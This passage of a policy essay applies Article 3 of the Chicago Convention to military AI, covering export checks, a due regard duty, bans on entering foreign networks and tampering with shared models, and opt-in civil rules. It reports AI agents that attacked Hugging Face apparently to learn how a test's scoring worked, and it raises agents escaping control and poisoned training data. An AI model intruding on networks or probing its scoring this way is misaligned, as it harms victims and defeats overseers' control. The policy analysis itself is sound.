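A government can turn away a foreign aircraft at the border or the airport, but a model can serve foreign users from a data centre at home, with only text crossing the border. If a military AI agent enters a foreign network, its traffic looks much like other traffic.

Governments could instead check things that cross borders visibly, such as chips and sales contracts. If Heron's developer sold a copy to the Norwegian army, a Canadian export licence could record the sale. Companies that rent out computing power could verify who their customers are. These checks would catch buyers who deal openly, but they would miss thieves, and an intelligence service could evade them by renting servers through a front company, much as the CIA apparently used front companies for its jets. The objection is therefore largely right. Mutual recognition of certificates, on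 which ICAO's system depends, would have to work through trade in chips and AI services, where governments can refuse a supplier but rarely see the model itself.

### A due regard duty for military AI

Nobody appears to have drafted detailed AI versions of the duties that Article 3 of the Chicago Convention places on governments, so any account of how they would work is conjecture.

Governments could easily accept an equivalent of Article 3(d), because many already claim to consider civilians when they make rules for military AI. OpenAI's contract quotes a Pentagon directive that requires "rigorous verification, validation, and testing" of AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous systems before deployment.

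As in aviation, each government would judge its own compliance with a due regard duty. Hegseth's order to put "any lawful use" in every AI contract would presumably be allowed, since he could answer that the law already protects civilians.

The duty would be more useful if the treaty named the subjects that military rules must cover and required governments to publish the rules, as Article 3 bis does for interception regulations. For agents that operate on public networks, the rules could cover isolation during tests, activity logs and an officer with the power to shut the agents down. For targeting, they could cover the conditions in which armed forces test a system. Simmons-Edler and colleagues give the example of a model that learned to recognise vehicles in forests and misidentifies them in a desert. After an accident, outsiders could at least compare the published rules with what happened.

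### Entering foreign networks without permission

An AI version of Article 3(c) might forbid a government's military AI from entering computer networks in another country without permission. Its main benefit would be to settle who is responsible. A government is answerable for a state aircraft that strays across a border by mistake, and it likewise could not excuse an intrusion by saying that its AI agents had exceeded their instructions. According to METR, the agents that attacked Hugging Face seem to have done so mainly to find out how the test's scoring worked, so governments are likely to try this defence.

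Governments would probably reject a complete ban on breaking into foreign networks, because doing so is an ordinary part of intelligence work. Even Anthropic's restricted policy for the Pentagon allowed offensive cyber operations. Air forces could accept Article 3(c) partly because they could still legally watch a coast from above the high seas. The internet has no equivalent of the high seas, since almost every server is in some country's territory.

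A breach would also be hard to prove, because an intruder can work through servers in other countries. Hugging Face disclosed the July attack, and four days later OpenAI, which could search its own records, established that its agents were probably responsible. If an attacker kept quiet, the victim might never learn who was responsible.

A narrower rule has better prospects. It could protect only certain civil networks, such as those of hospitals and air traffic control, and require a government to warn the affected country promptly if one of its AI agents escaped its control. The duty to warn would resemble ICAO's rule on missile firings near airways. North Korea has ignored that rule at times, but most governments would have little reason to hide an accident that they also wanted to stop.

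### A counterpart to Article 3 bis

An AI counterpart to Article 3 bis would have to prohibit an act that outsiders can recognise. The obvious candidates are mass domestic surveillance and AI that controls weapons on its own, which Anthropic and OpenAI have both tried to rule out.

A surveillance ban would be hard to fit into such a treaty because it concerns what a government does to its own people, mostly out of sight. A ban on autonomous killing fits better, but outsiders inspecting a wrecked vehicle could not tell whether a person or a program had targeted it. Governments also disagree about such a ban, as the talks on autonomous weapons have shown.

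The Anthropic dispute does not prove that governments would refuse all prohibitions. OpenAI reports that the Pentagon considered mass domestic surveillance illegal and accepted an explicit clause against deliberate domestic surveillance. Hegseth objected mainly to a supplier having a veto. A treaty rule would meet that objection because the government itself would be making the commitment, but it would raise another objection about foreign influence over American forces.

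A different prohibition may suit models that civilians and armed forces share. If one model helps a hospital plan operations and an army choose targets, the army's enemy has a reason to corrupt it, for instance by tampering with the training data, and the hospital's patients would suffer too. The treaty could prohibit governments from secretly altering a model in civil use. Any government would find it hard to oppose this rule in public, and the same difficulty helped Article 3 bis to pass. But tampering is much harder to detect than a missile, and the developer would hold the evidence. A government at war could also argue that a model used by the enemy's army was a legitimate target, which is close to Russia's argument about Article 89.

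### Letting governments opt in

An AI treaty could let a defence ministry choose to apply the civil rules to parts of its work, as European aviation law allows for state flights.

Office work would be the natural place to start. Much of what people do on GenAI.mil presumably differs little from what civil servants do with the same models, and the Pentagon already uses shared certification to save effort. In June 2025 it joined the General Services Administration, which buys for the civil government, in authorising Claude under a federal cloud security programme. The Pentagon's separate security clearance for Anthropic took 18 months. A ministry that accepted an international agency's test results could avoid repeating some of the tests on each new model, which would save more work the more models it used and the more often it replaced them.

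Opting in would be less attractive for intelligence and targeting, because the ministry would have to reveal how it used the model in order to show that it met the standards. Allies might provide some pressure. Several of them use Maven to share intelligence with the United States, and an army that acts on a target identified by another country's AI has good reason to ask how that AI was tested. But it would probably ask the Americans privately, and an agency would learn the answer only if both governments agreed to share it.
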